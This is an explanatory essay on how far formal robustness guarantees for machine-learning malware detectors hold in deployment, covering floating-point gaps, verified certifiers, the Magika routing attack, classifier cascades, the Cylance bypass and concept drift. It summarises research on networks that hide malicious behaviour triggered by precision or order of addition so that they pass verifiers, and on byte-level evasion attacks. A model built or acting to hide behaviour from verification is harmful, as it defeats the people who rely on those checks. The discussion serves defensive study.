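A malware detector can withstand every packer only if it extracts similar features from all programs that behave alike. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so even a good extractor will handle only some packers. A mail gateway can instead reject attachments it cannot unpack. That would stop this attack without changing the classifier, but it would also block password-protected archives and some legitimate software.

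## Does the proof hold for the software that runs?

Even if a vendor's features match real files, the theorem covers the classifier as a formula in exact arithmetic. The scanner that runs it rounds its numbers, and the hardware may add them in a different order each time. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap. Its effect is usually tiny for an honestly built network but becomes serious if someone malicious supplied the model. Bugs in the software that issues certificates can do even more damage.

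### How the program differs from the formula

Most neural networks run in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the usual choice, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. Consider the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

The exact answer is 1. In single precision, the numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$ and the subtraction gives 0. Double precision has room for the extra digit and gives 1.

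The order of operations also matters. A single-precision program that subtracts first computes $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ and gets 1, but one that adds 1 first gets 0. If this result were a file's score and a scanner quarantined files scoring above 0, the scanner would quarantine the file in the first case and deliver it in the second.

The vendor often doesn't choose the order of operations. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores. Machine-learning compilers pick whichever algorithm looks fastest for the current load. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report of graphics processors switching between four ways of computing the same layer. Other software merges neighbouring layers to save time, and mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as exponentials.

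File conversion adds another difference. Verifiers usually read networks in an exchange format called ONNX, so the vendor has to convert the network first. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. An ONNX file doesn't record the order of additions, and the format's documentation barely defines some operations. For convolution, which slides a small filter across the input, it says only that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Two programs could follow that description and produce slightly different results.

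### Soundness in practice

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a stricter kind of soundness for verifiers. Let $r(x)$ be the set of outputs that the deployed program could produce for input $x$, given its hardware, its precision and the orders in which it might add numbers. A verifier is practically sound if, whenever it declares a property proved, every output in $r(x)$ has that property for every computer-representable $x$ in the box. Ordinary soundness concerns only the exact value $f(x)$.

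They prove that interval arithmetic does not guarantee practical soundness, even when it allows for rounding by moving each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The sum above shows why. A single-precision verifier that adds before subtracting places $2^{24} + 1$ between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$, so its final interval runs from 0 to 2, which includes both possible answers. A verifier that subtracts first never has to round, so its interval contains only 1. That is the formula's exact value, but a program that adds first returns 0, which is outside the interval.

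Interval arithmetic is therefore safe if the verifier knows and follows the program's exact order of operations and precision. If the program might use any order, there are always some inputs for which a verifier can miss a possible output. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't help. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. The tighter methods that carry linear expressions through the network have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

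A malicious supplier can exploit this by building a network that behaves normally in one computing environment and differently in another. Szász and colleagues made five such networks from a classifier of handwritten digits. Each got 98.11% of test images right when it behaved normally and 0.11% when it didn't. One network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor and software when the processor handled ten images at a time instead of one.

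They then ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. (β-CROWN is one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN.) They gave each verifier 100 images to certify, and it passed only if it certified none.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Verifiers that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | none |
| Order of addition, easiest version | all eight |
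| Order of addition, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
| Order of addition, hardest version | none |

Szász and colleagues put the four passes on the harder version down to luck, since their theorems show that these methods offer no guarantee.

The test is strict in two ways. First, the hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so the verifiers' answers were right for every environment tested. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. Second, in the precision test, each verifier ran at a precision where the network behaved normally. The result shows that a proof calculated in one precision does not cover a program that runs in another. This mismatch is still common, since nine of the ten configurations they tested used double precision and most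 deployed networks use single.

An attacker targeting a mail scanner this way has to supply the classifier and know enough about the computers that will run it. A criminal who can only send attachments can't do that. A vendor that downloads a model from a stranger is exposed, but one that trains its own has little to fear except from insiders. Running the test set on the production machines would reveal a drop to 0.11% accuracy, but would probably miss hidden behaviour that affects only a few files.

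### How large accidental errors are

In single precision, rounding changes the result of each operation by a fraction of at most $u = 2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. When a neuron adds up $n$ products of weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the total error, for any order of addition, to roughly

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|.$$

The two-feature scanner's score for the malicious file at $(1, 0.5)$ adds terms of size 2, 1.5 and 1. The rounding error is at most about $3 \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times 4.5$, or less than one millionth, and the file's score is 1.5 above the threshold. For a neuron with 2,381 inputs, as in the Windows malware classifiers, the bound is about 0.014 if the absolute values of its weight-input products add up to 100. Actual errors are usually much smaller because roundings up and down mostly cancel, but large weights in later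 layers can magnify them.

Much larger figures appear in the literature, but they include effects other than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repeats of the same training run on different platforms. Those runs probably produced different networks, because training can amplify small differences. They also cite a 6% difference for a complete image-recognition pipeline, which includes camera noise and image processing. Neither figure measures how often a single trained network changes its answer on another machine.

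If nobody has tampered with the weights, rounding should affect only files that score extremely close to the threshold. Attackers can search for such inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that finds floating-point counterexamples to certificates proved over real numbers, and Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that reordering a network's operations is enough to create misclassified inputs. These attacks break the proofs, but they are of little use to a malware author, since anyone who can bring a file within a millionth of the threshold can probably lower its score by another millionth without exploiting rounding.

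### Safety margins and whole numbers

The simplest fix is to require a margin. If rounding can change the score by at most $\delta$ anywhere in the box, and the exact score stays above $\tau + \delta$, then the program's score stays above $\tau$. For the two-feature scanner, the lowest exact score was 0.5 when each feature could move by up to 0.2, so a $\delta$ of a millionth makes no practical difference. It also shrinks the certified radius of 0.3 by less than a millionth.

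A verifier has to calculate the rounding error bound $\delta$ from the network's actual weights instead of assuming that it is small. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in single precision, the formula gives a bound of about 6. The exact answer is 1, so a verifier that required this margin would not certify any result that depended on this sum. Because the bound holds for every order of addition, the check would also protect a buyer from a network built to malfunction under one particular order.

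Szász and colleagues don't test this remedy. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because verification would otherwise take too much computation. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary layers, where this bound is quick to compute, although it is loose and would leave some robust inputs without certificates. Convolutions are harder because the software may switch to an algorithm that performs different operations, and each algorithm needs its own bound.

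Another repair is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit. If the scanner counted in hundredths, the malicious file's score would be $200 - 150 + 100 = 150$, regardless of the order in which the terms were added. Sums of whole numbers are exact as long as the running total fits in the space reserved for it. Many networks already run on 8-bit integers to save memory and power, and some use only two or three values per weight.

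Rounding the weights to whole units produces a new network, so a certificate for the original does not apply to it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifying the new network requires methods such as integer programming or logical formulas over bits, which differ from those that mainstream tools like Marabou and α,β-CROWN use. Rounding the weights and verifying the result still looks worthwhile for malware classifiers as small as some in the published studies, which have 16 hidden neurons or fewer.

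In principle, a vendor could verify the program's code instead of the formula. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers perform poorly on neural-network code because of its size and complexity, and that a vendor would need the source code of every library the program uses. Automated testing currently finds more faults, but it can't prove that none remain.

### Proofs that another program can check

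Because verifiers sometimes return a wrong "proved", some of them also write out a proof, which a much simpler program can check.

The earlier network with two hidden neurons gives a simple example of such a proof. Its score equals $2b - 0.5$ throughout the box, and $b$ is at least 0.3. A violation would need a score of 0 or less, which means $2b \le 0.5$. The proof supplies the multiplier 2, and the checker multiplies $b \ge 0.3$ by it to get $2b \ge 0.6$. This contradicts $2b \le 0.5$, so no violation exists. The verifier may need a long search to find the right multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add. A proof for a larger network needs one such contradiction for each combination of active and inactive neurons that the verifier could not rule out in some other way.

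Marabou can already produce proofs for several kinds of network. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. It uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. With such a checker, the proofs about the car and the dosing controller would no longer have to rely on Marabou's unchecked results.

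Checkable proofs guard against bugs in the verifier, but they don't show that the guarantee holds for the software that runs, because they still prove a statement about a network that calculates with real numbers.

### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified the code that issues certificates. They began by examining an existing certifier, written by Leino and colleagues, and found three faults that an attacker could exploit:

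- A bug made it underestimate how fast some networks' outputs can change. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that barely affected its true sensitivity. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images at an $L_2$ radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
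- It certified any input for which all the network's outputs were equal, at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes, so it is not robust at all.
- For a network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, rounding made the certifier calculate that the outputs could never change, so it certified everything.

Only the last of these comes from rounding. The others are ordinary programming mistakes, and better arithmetic would not have prevented them.

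Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The first of its two stages runs once, after training, and calculates a Lipschitz bound $L_{ij}$ for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the difference between outputs $i$ and $j$ can change. It calculates this bound by multiplying bounds on how much each layer can stretch a vector.

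Leino and colleagues had estimated the stretch by repeatedly applying the layer to a random vector. This estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number too small to be safe. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Gram iteration replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^T M$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, the true stretch is 2. The method gives 2.236 with no iterations, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two.

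The second stage runs for every input. If the network gives class $j$ the highest output, the program checks for each other class $i$ that

$$N_j(x) - N_i(x) > \epsilon L_{ij}.$$

If all the checks succeed, no input within a straight-line distance of $\epsilon$ can get a different class. In the two-feature scanner, the score changes by at most $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.61$ per unit of distance. The malicious file's score is 1.5 above the threshold, so this check would certify it for any $\epsilon$ up to about 0.41.

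The proof covers the code of both stages. Both stages use exact fractions, so rounding cannot make the certifier issue a false certificate from the numbers it receives. Tobler and colleagues assumed a few textbook facts about vectors and matrices instead of proving them, which is a small risk. Users also have to trust Dafny and its compiler. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each neuron.

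It also treats the network as if it used real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating point. Tobler and colleagues list this gap as a priority for future work. A margin could close this gap too. If rounding changes each output by at most $\delta$ throughout the region, a difference greater than $\epsilon L_{ij} + 4\delta$ is enough, because the proof compares two outputs at each of two inputs, and each of those four values can be off by $\delta$.

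The table gives their results on three sets of images, including Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing. The last column shows how far the verified robust accuracy fell below the figure from Leino and colleagues' unverified software for the same network.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Ordinary accuracy | Radius ($L_2$) | Time for first stage | Verified robust accuracy | Loss (percentage points) |
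|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | 0.22 |

Using verified code therefore barely lowers certified accuracy for a given network, but the restriction to simple networks lowers it far more. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified method with a more advanced design that reaches 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

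The second stage took about 8 milliseconds per input on a 2021 laptop, regardless of the network's size. At that speed, checking a million attachments would take a little over two hours. A vendor that retrained its classifier would have to repeat the first stage before issuing new certificates, which would be awkward if that stage took 19 hours rather than 20 minutes.

### Whether AI-written proofs lower the cost

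Tobler and colleagues estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. For decades this limited such proofs to a few important systems, like the seL4 kernel, but AI greatly reduced the effort in 2026.

The largest example is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that they used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on a compiler having translated the source correctly. Similar proofs could cover the libraries that a scanner uses to unpack and read attachments.

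*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its author, a formal-methods specialist working alone, used AI agents to build a verified system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The work took five weeks on consumer AI subscriptions, whereas expert teams had spent years on earlier systems of this kind. The author does not claim that other researchers could do the same, and a specialist is better placed than most engineers to notice when an AI has proved the wrong thing.

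Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them. The British research agency ARIA made this argument in a 2026 call for projects, writing that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the projects ARIA funded, which aims to build software that runs language models and has machine-checked guarantees. One goal is to keep customers isolated from each other when their queries share a graphics processor. The project has only recently begun.

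A proof checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one a customer needs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification and agrees that AI has made it mainstream, but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified". This confusion may become more common as proofs become easier to produce.

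For a scanner vendor, the code around the network now looks like the easiest place to start verifying. The feature extractor, the ONNX converter and the certifier are ordinary programs whose behaviour an engineer can specify. The numerical libraries that run the network are harder to verify, because some are closed-source and their order of operations can change between runs. A vendor could avoid much of that difficulty by running a small classifier in integer arithmetic on an ordinary processor, with code short enough to verify.

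## What happens when the classifier is one part of a pipeline?

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes a fast check for signatures of known malware, followed by programs that identify the file's type and then a scanner specialised in that type. One of the programs that identify types is Magika, an open-source neural network. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF scanner may never receive it, in which case even a perfect proof of that scanner's robustness would make no difference.

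### Thirteen bytes

Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the start, middle and end) and chooses among 113 file types. According to Google, it identifies types 12% better by F1 score than earlier rule-based systems and lets 11% more files reach the scanners for malicious documents. So it probably made Gmail safer against ordinary malware. But its developers had warned that they did not design it to resist attacks.

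At the time of the study, Gmail used the same version of Magika that anyone could download. Nasr and colleagues took ten files of each type and searched for small changes that would make Magika misidentify them. Changing five bytes was enough for 90% of the files. Many of those files would no longer have opened, so the researchers repeated the test on seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and JavaScript, and changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does. Changing 13 bytes worked 90% of the time in every format.

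These figures show how often Magika chose the wrong type, not how often malware reached an inbox. For the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues report a single demonstration. With Google's permission, they mailed a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. The test had several conditions:

- The PDF was one that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the signature check was unlikely to stop it.
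- The researchers removed the file extension. Gmail seemed to send any file ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika returned, and it refused ".exe" files outright.
- They also altered the file to mislead older tools that identify file types.
- The recipient's computer has to open a file with no extension. Ubuntu 22 did, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension back.

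The account of the test gives no result for a case where Magika correctly identified the same PDF, also without its extension. The demonstration therefore shows that a misrouted file can get through, but it is weaker evidence that the PDF scanner would have caught the file if it had been routed there.

### Hiding the router's input

Keeping the deployed model private gives little protection against an attacker who can train many copies of it. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika with different random numbers, ten-byte changes designed for one copy fooled another only 35% of the time. But changes designed to fool many copies at once succeeded almost as often as a direct attack. Varying the network's design or the bytes it reads only made the attack take more effort. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against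 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%.

Google instead deployed a version that scrambles the bytes before they reach the network, using one round of AES encryption and a secret key. The network is trained on scrambled bytes and can still recognise file types. Against this version, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

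The 20% figure covers only attackers who prepare their files on substitute models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can query the real system many times or obtains the key could do better. Attackers can also try more than once. If each file had an independent 20% chance of being misrouted, five files would give a 67% chance of at least one misrouting.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make the router hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the pipeline. That is a sensible goal for a mail service, and the defence may well achieve it. But the defence provides no certificate, so a proof about Gmail can't rely on it.

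### How certificates combine

A proof about the pipeline must show that the pipeline stops every version of a malicious file that an attacker might send. The way the components are connected determines what each one must contribute. The part of the three-step method that concerns the surrounding program covers these connections.

Suppose a pipeline stops an input when any one detector flags it. If one detector returns "malicious" for every version in $V$, the pipeline stops every version, even if the other detectors are uncertified or wrong. When several detectors have certified radii in the same measure, the largest radius applies to the pipeline.

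Now suppose the pipeline quarantines a file only if all its detectors agree. One "benign" verdict releases the file, so every detector needs a certificate for the whole of $V$, and the pipeline gets the smallest radius. The same rule applies to a router, which can send the file to the wrong scanner, and to an allow-list, which can release it. (A router's mistake is harmless if the other scanner would also catch the file, but a scanner for Windows programs is unlikely to catch a malicious PDF.)

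In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) built an image classifier this way. Its router sends each image either to a smoothed classifier that has certificates or to a more accurate one that has none. The combined certified radius is the smaller of the router's and the smoothed classifier's, and it is zero if the router picks the accurate model. Both certificates are statistical, so each gets half of the permitted chance of error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one setting reached 80.0% ordinary accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ radius of 1, compared with 57.2% and 42.2% for the smoothed classifier alone. This compromise is attractive for photographs, but a malware author could choose files that the router already sends to the uncertified model.

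The certificates also have to cover the same changes. A router's certificate might count changed bytes while a scanner's measures changes in features, and someone has to translate one into the other before taking the minimum. If a conversion $e$ can magnify a change by a factor of up to $K$,

$$\|e(z) - e(z')\| \le K\,\|z - z'\|,$$

then a radius of $r$ after the conversion guarantees only $r/K$ before it. A conversion that magnifies changes fourfold cuts a radius of 0.2 to 0.05.

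The factor can be much larger than four. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts the bytes that follow, so it can change hundreds of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. A certificate for ten replaced bytes at the network's input might not cover even one inserted byte. Scrambling, the defence that makes Magika harder to attack, would also make it harder to certify. A full round of AES spreads a change in one byte across four, so a certificate for eight changed bytes after scrambling would cover only two in the file.

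The shares of certified files combine in a similar way. Suppose 90% of malware has a certificate at the router and 85% at the scanner, both for the same changes. If the 10% without a router certificate all fall within the 15% without a scanner certificate, 85% of malware is certified at both stages. If the two groups don't overlap, the share is 75%. Multiplying the two shares gives 76.5%, but that assumes the failures to certify are independent, which nobody has shown. With five components at 95% each, the share certified at every stage could also be as low as 75%.

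### Applying the rules to Gmail

For a malicious PDF without an extension, Gmail's checks amount roughly to this:

$$\text{stop} = \text{signature match} \;\text{ or }\; (\text{sent to PDF scanner and scanner returns "malicious"}).$$

New malware has no signature, so a proof would need certificates for both the routing and the scanner. The attack on Magika fooled it on 90% of the test files by changing five bytes, so at most 10% of those files could have had a routing certificate covering any five byte changes. If malware resembles those files and the pipeline relies on Magika alone for routing, at most 10% of malware could have such a certificate for the whole pipeline, however robust the PDF scanner is.

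Changing how Gmail routes files looks easier than certifying Magika. Gmail could send a file to the PDF scanner whenever the extension, a simple rule or Magika indicates a PDF. This would mean more scanning, but Magika alone could no longer keep a file from the scanner, and a proof would need only one of the three tests to be reliable. For example, if the PDF readers Gmail's customers use all reject files without a certain marker, a rule that looks for the marker would find every PDF that works in those readers. An engineer could verify that rule in an afternoon. A mail gateway could also refuse files whose extension is missing or doesn't match their contents, which would have stopped the demonstration.

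### The price in false alarms

If any detector in a pipeline can raise the alarm, the pipeline's false positive rate is at least the highest rate among its detectors and at most the sum of their rates. For example, adding the verified PDF classifier from the earlier study, which has a false positive rate of 0.56%, to a scanner with a rate of 0.07% would give between 5,600 and 6,300 false alarms per million harmless PDFs.

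In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) measured this on a Windows malware detection pipeline that stops at the first alarm. The pipeline applies 2,700 signature rules, then MalConv (the network that reads raw bytes), then boosted trees, and finally Nebula, a network that analyses a record of the program's behaviour in an emulator. The table gives the share of malware caught, then the false positive rate, both in percent, on two collections of files.

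| Detector | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 15 / 0.52 | 34 / 0.89 |
| MalConv | 78 / 2.0 | 74 / 4.8 |
| Boosted trees | 91 / 0.41 | 75 / 0.28 |
| Nebula | 23 / 2.3 | 41 / 0.78 |
| Whole pipeline | 94 / 4.1 | 89 / 6.4 |

The pipeline's false positive rates are a little below the sums of its detectors' individual rates (5.2% and 6.8%), since some harmless files trigger more than one detector. Compared with boosted trees alone, the pipeline catches 3 percentage points more malware in the first collection but raises ten times as many false alarms. In the second, it catches 14 points more and raises about 23 times as many. The pipeline would quarantine 41,000 to 64,000 of every million harmless programs, which few mail administrators would accept, although Ponte and colleagues call its false positive rate extremely low.

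Detectors can also fail to return a verdict. On its own, Nebula could not analyse 39% of the files in the first collection and 45% in the second. The pipeline skips a detector that fails, and treats a file as harmless if no detector flags it. When Ponte and colleagues treated failures as malicious instead, the false positive rate rose to 38% in the first collection and 26% in the second.

Their choice is understandable, but it lets an attacker evade a detector by crashing it. Feature extraction for the boosted trees failed on 5.4% of the files in the first collection, and a certificate for the trees would not protect against malware modified to cause such a failure. A vendor would also have to prove that the extractor works on every file in $V$, or else quarantine the files it can't process. MalConv had no failures because it needs no feature extraction, so a certified detector of raw bytes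 is a good candidate for the one detector the proof relies on.

Even the signature rules need checking. When Ponte and colleagues added harmless content to malware, some rules stopped matching because the files now exceeded the rules' size limits. Other rules began to match because the added content contained patterns those rules match.

### Files with two correct types

Real attackers also exploit routing, usually without attacking a neural network. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats, such as an image that is also a program. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched public reports on cyberattacks and found 15 attack chains that used such files. One belonged to IcedID, among the most widespread malware of 2022, and another to Lazarus, a North Korean group.

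Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. They suspect that the products identified the files as images and never analysed the Java part, though they can't prove it. In a 2012 study they cite, ambiguous files of this kind got past 20 of 36 malware detectors.

A robust router would not solve this problem. Suppose a router returns "JPEG" for such a file and has a certificate that small changes won't alter the answer. The certificate is valid and the answer is correct, but the file still never reaches the scanner for Java programs. The proof would have to show instead that the router names every format in which the file works.

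Koch and colleagues trained a network to recognise polyglots and list all their formats, so that a pipeline can send each file to several scanners. It reached an F1 score of 99.20% at telling polyglots from ordinary files, while the best existing tool reached 93.32%. They did not test the network against attackers who try to evade it. They also wrote a tool that rebuilds image files and discards everything that isn't part of the picture. It disarmed every polyglot in a random sample they checked by hand. Rebuilding seems a better foundation for a proof than detection, because the recipient gets a file that the defender's software wrote, and an engineer can verify that software.

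### Passing uncertain inputs to another model

Some systems use a cascade of models, in which an input passes to the next model if the current one cannot certify its own answer. The system returns the first certified answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this answer's certificate may not hold for the cascade as a whole, even if every model's own certificates are correct.

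An example with one feature $x$ shows why. Suppose model 1 returns "malicious" when $x$ is above 1, and model 2 returns "malicious" when $x$ is above 0.5. Each certifies its answer against changes of up to 0.2 if $x$ is more than 0.2 from its threshold. For a malicious file at $x = 0.9$, model 1 is too close to its threshold to give a certificate, so the cascade uses model 2, which returns "malicious" with a certificate. The attacker then lowers $x$ by 0.15 to 0.75. Now $x$ is 0.25 below model 1's threshold, so model 1 returns "benign" with a certificate and the cascade stops there. Both certificates are correct, but the small change altered which model gave the answer.

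Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades of image classifiers. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all test images, with changes measured in $L_\infty$. The last column gives the percentage that the cascade still classified correctly under attack.

| Images and size of change | Certified, best single model | Claimed as certified, cascade | Survived attack, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
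| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 9.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |

The cascade's certificates were nearly worthless on digits, but the damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The paper states that cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than their best single model's certified accuracy, but its results show this in only 7 of 15 cases, all of them with digits. A better attack might lower the figures in the other eight cases, but the claimed certificates are invalid regardless.

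Mangal and colleagues also give a sound voting rule, which assumes that any model without a certificate might switch to the rival answer. If two of three detectors return "malicious" with certificates and the third has none, the vote is safe because "malicious" still wins two to one at worst. In a constructed example, three models are each certified on half the inputs, and their vote is certified on 75%. The researchers found such gains hard to obtain on realistic data, because the models must be robust on different inputs but still overlap enough to form majorities.

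*PROTECTION* (Ibadulla and Asad, 2026) applies a related idea to an intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. A solver checks whether small changes to a training example can move a classifier's output probability into a band around the decision boundary. If they can, the system reassigns the example to another classifier. Training continues until some classifier passes this check for every training example.

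Whether this protects the whole detector depends on how the detector passes new traffic from one classifier to the next. Suppose the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and a flow goes to the second classifier when the first classifier's probability falls inside it. A malicious flow at 0.45 goes to the second classifier, which may return "malicious" with a proof that no small change to the flow would alter that answer. But if one of those changes lowers the first classifier's probability to 0.35, the detector accepts the flow as harmless and never runs the second classifier. The reassigned examples are especially vulnerable because the first classifier failed the robustness check on them.

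The argument would hold if the solver also proved that, for each reassigned malicious example, no permitted change makes an earlier classifier confidently return "harmless". The earlier classifier could then only raise the alarm or pass the flow on, and both outcomes are safe. Ibadulla and Asad also use the solver to test the finished ensemble against various changes and attacks. This would catch the problem for the inputs tested, if the solver's formulas include the hand-off. Alternatively, the detector could run every classifier and accept any alarm, which would need no extra proof but would let through the false alarms of every classifier.

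### An antivirus that could overrule its own model

Cylance, an antivirus product, used a neural network with about 7,000 features to score Windows programs from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). The security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and found a second mechanism that could override the score (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019). This mechanism compared each program with a few dozen stored profiles and allowed or blocked the program if it was close enough to one. Skylight Cyber guessed that the vendor had added the profiles as a quick fix for the network's mistakes.

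The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the allowed programs, but decided this would probably fail because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. However, one profile was named after a popular online game, and they suspected that the vendor had also retrained the main network to accept that game. They appended text from the game to a known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The same method got almost 90% of 384 malicious files past the network. The override had led the researchers to the game, but the attack worked on the main network.

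BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed how serious this was. The company wrote in a statement (BlackBerry, 2019) that the technique bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The other components help only if they detect the same files, and when Skylight Cyber ran modified malware on machines protected by Cylance, nothing blocked it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the vendor's own tests found a success rate of 50%, which is still very high for an attack that takes almost no skill.

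BlackBerry added checks for tampering, made the model detect features with too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack but thought attackers could almost certainly devise others by manipulating the remaining features. It recommended combining machine learning with signatures, rules and separate checks at the mail server.

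A certificate for Cylance's main model would have ruled out the published attack only if it covered the appended text. It would not have covered the override, which could release a file that closely matched an allowed profile, whatever the model's score. A guarantee for this kind of override is fairly easy to prove. If a malicious file is at distance $D$ from the nearest allowed profile and the override accepts anything within distance $t$, no change smaller than $D - t$, measured in the override's own features, can get the file accepted. For example, if $D = 5$ and $t = 1$, the change must be at least 4.

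A vendor can avoid even this calculation by allowing only exact copies of approved programs, identified by a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make malware match an approved program's hash when the hash function is a modern one, so an attacker could not use the list to get an altered file allowed. The vendor would have to add a new hash whenever the game's developer released an update, which may be why an engineer short of time would prefer to allow any similar file.

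## Does the guarantee last once the system is in use?

A proof about a classifier holds as long as the weights stay the same, but it can stop protecting a mail server much sooner. New malware may differ from the certified files, and attackers may switch to files that the proof never covered. The vendor may also retrain the classifier, and the old proof doesn't apply to the new weights.

### How malware detectors age

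Concept drift is a change over time in how a classifier's inputs relate to the correct labels. To measure it, Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 (*LAMDA*, 2025). They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a version of boosted trees, averaged over the years in each period.

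| Test apps from | F1 score | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector got worse even as its false positive rate halved. An administrator who judged the detector by complaints about quarantined files would have thought it was improving. Certificates would not have helped either, since a missed file can only get a certificate for the wrong label. On average over 2018–25, at most 36% of the malware could have had a certificate for the correct label.

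No vendor would go 11 years without updating a detector, so these figures are an extreme case. F1 also falls partly because some of the later years contain little malware. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how much malware the data contains.

Drift can be much slower. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a detector based on EMBER fell from 0.948 on files first seen between June and September 2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. Estimates for the same detector can also differ. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, an Android detector, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021, while *MARD* (2026) reports 71.4% for 2021. Both papers use CL-Malware as a baseline for their own systems, so neither team had much reason to maximize its accuracy.

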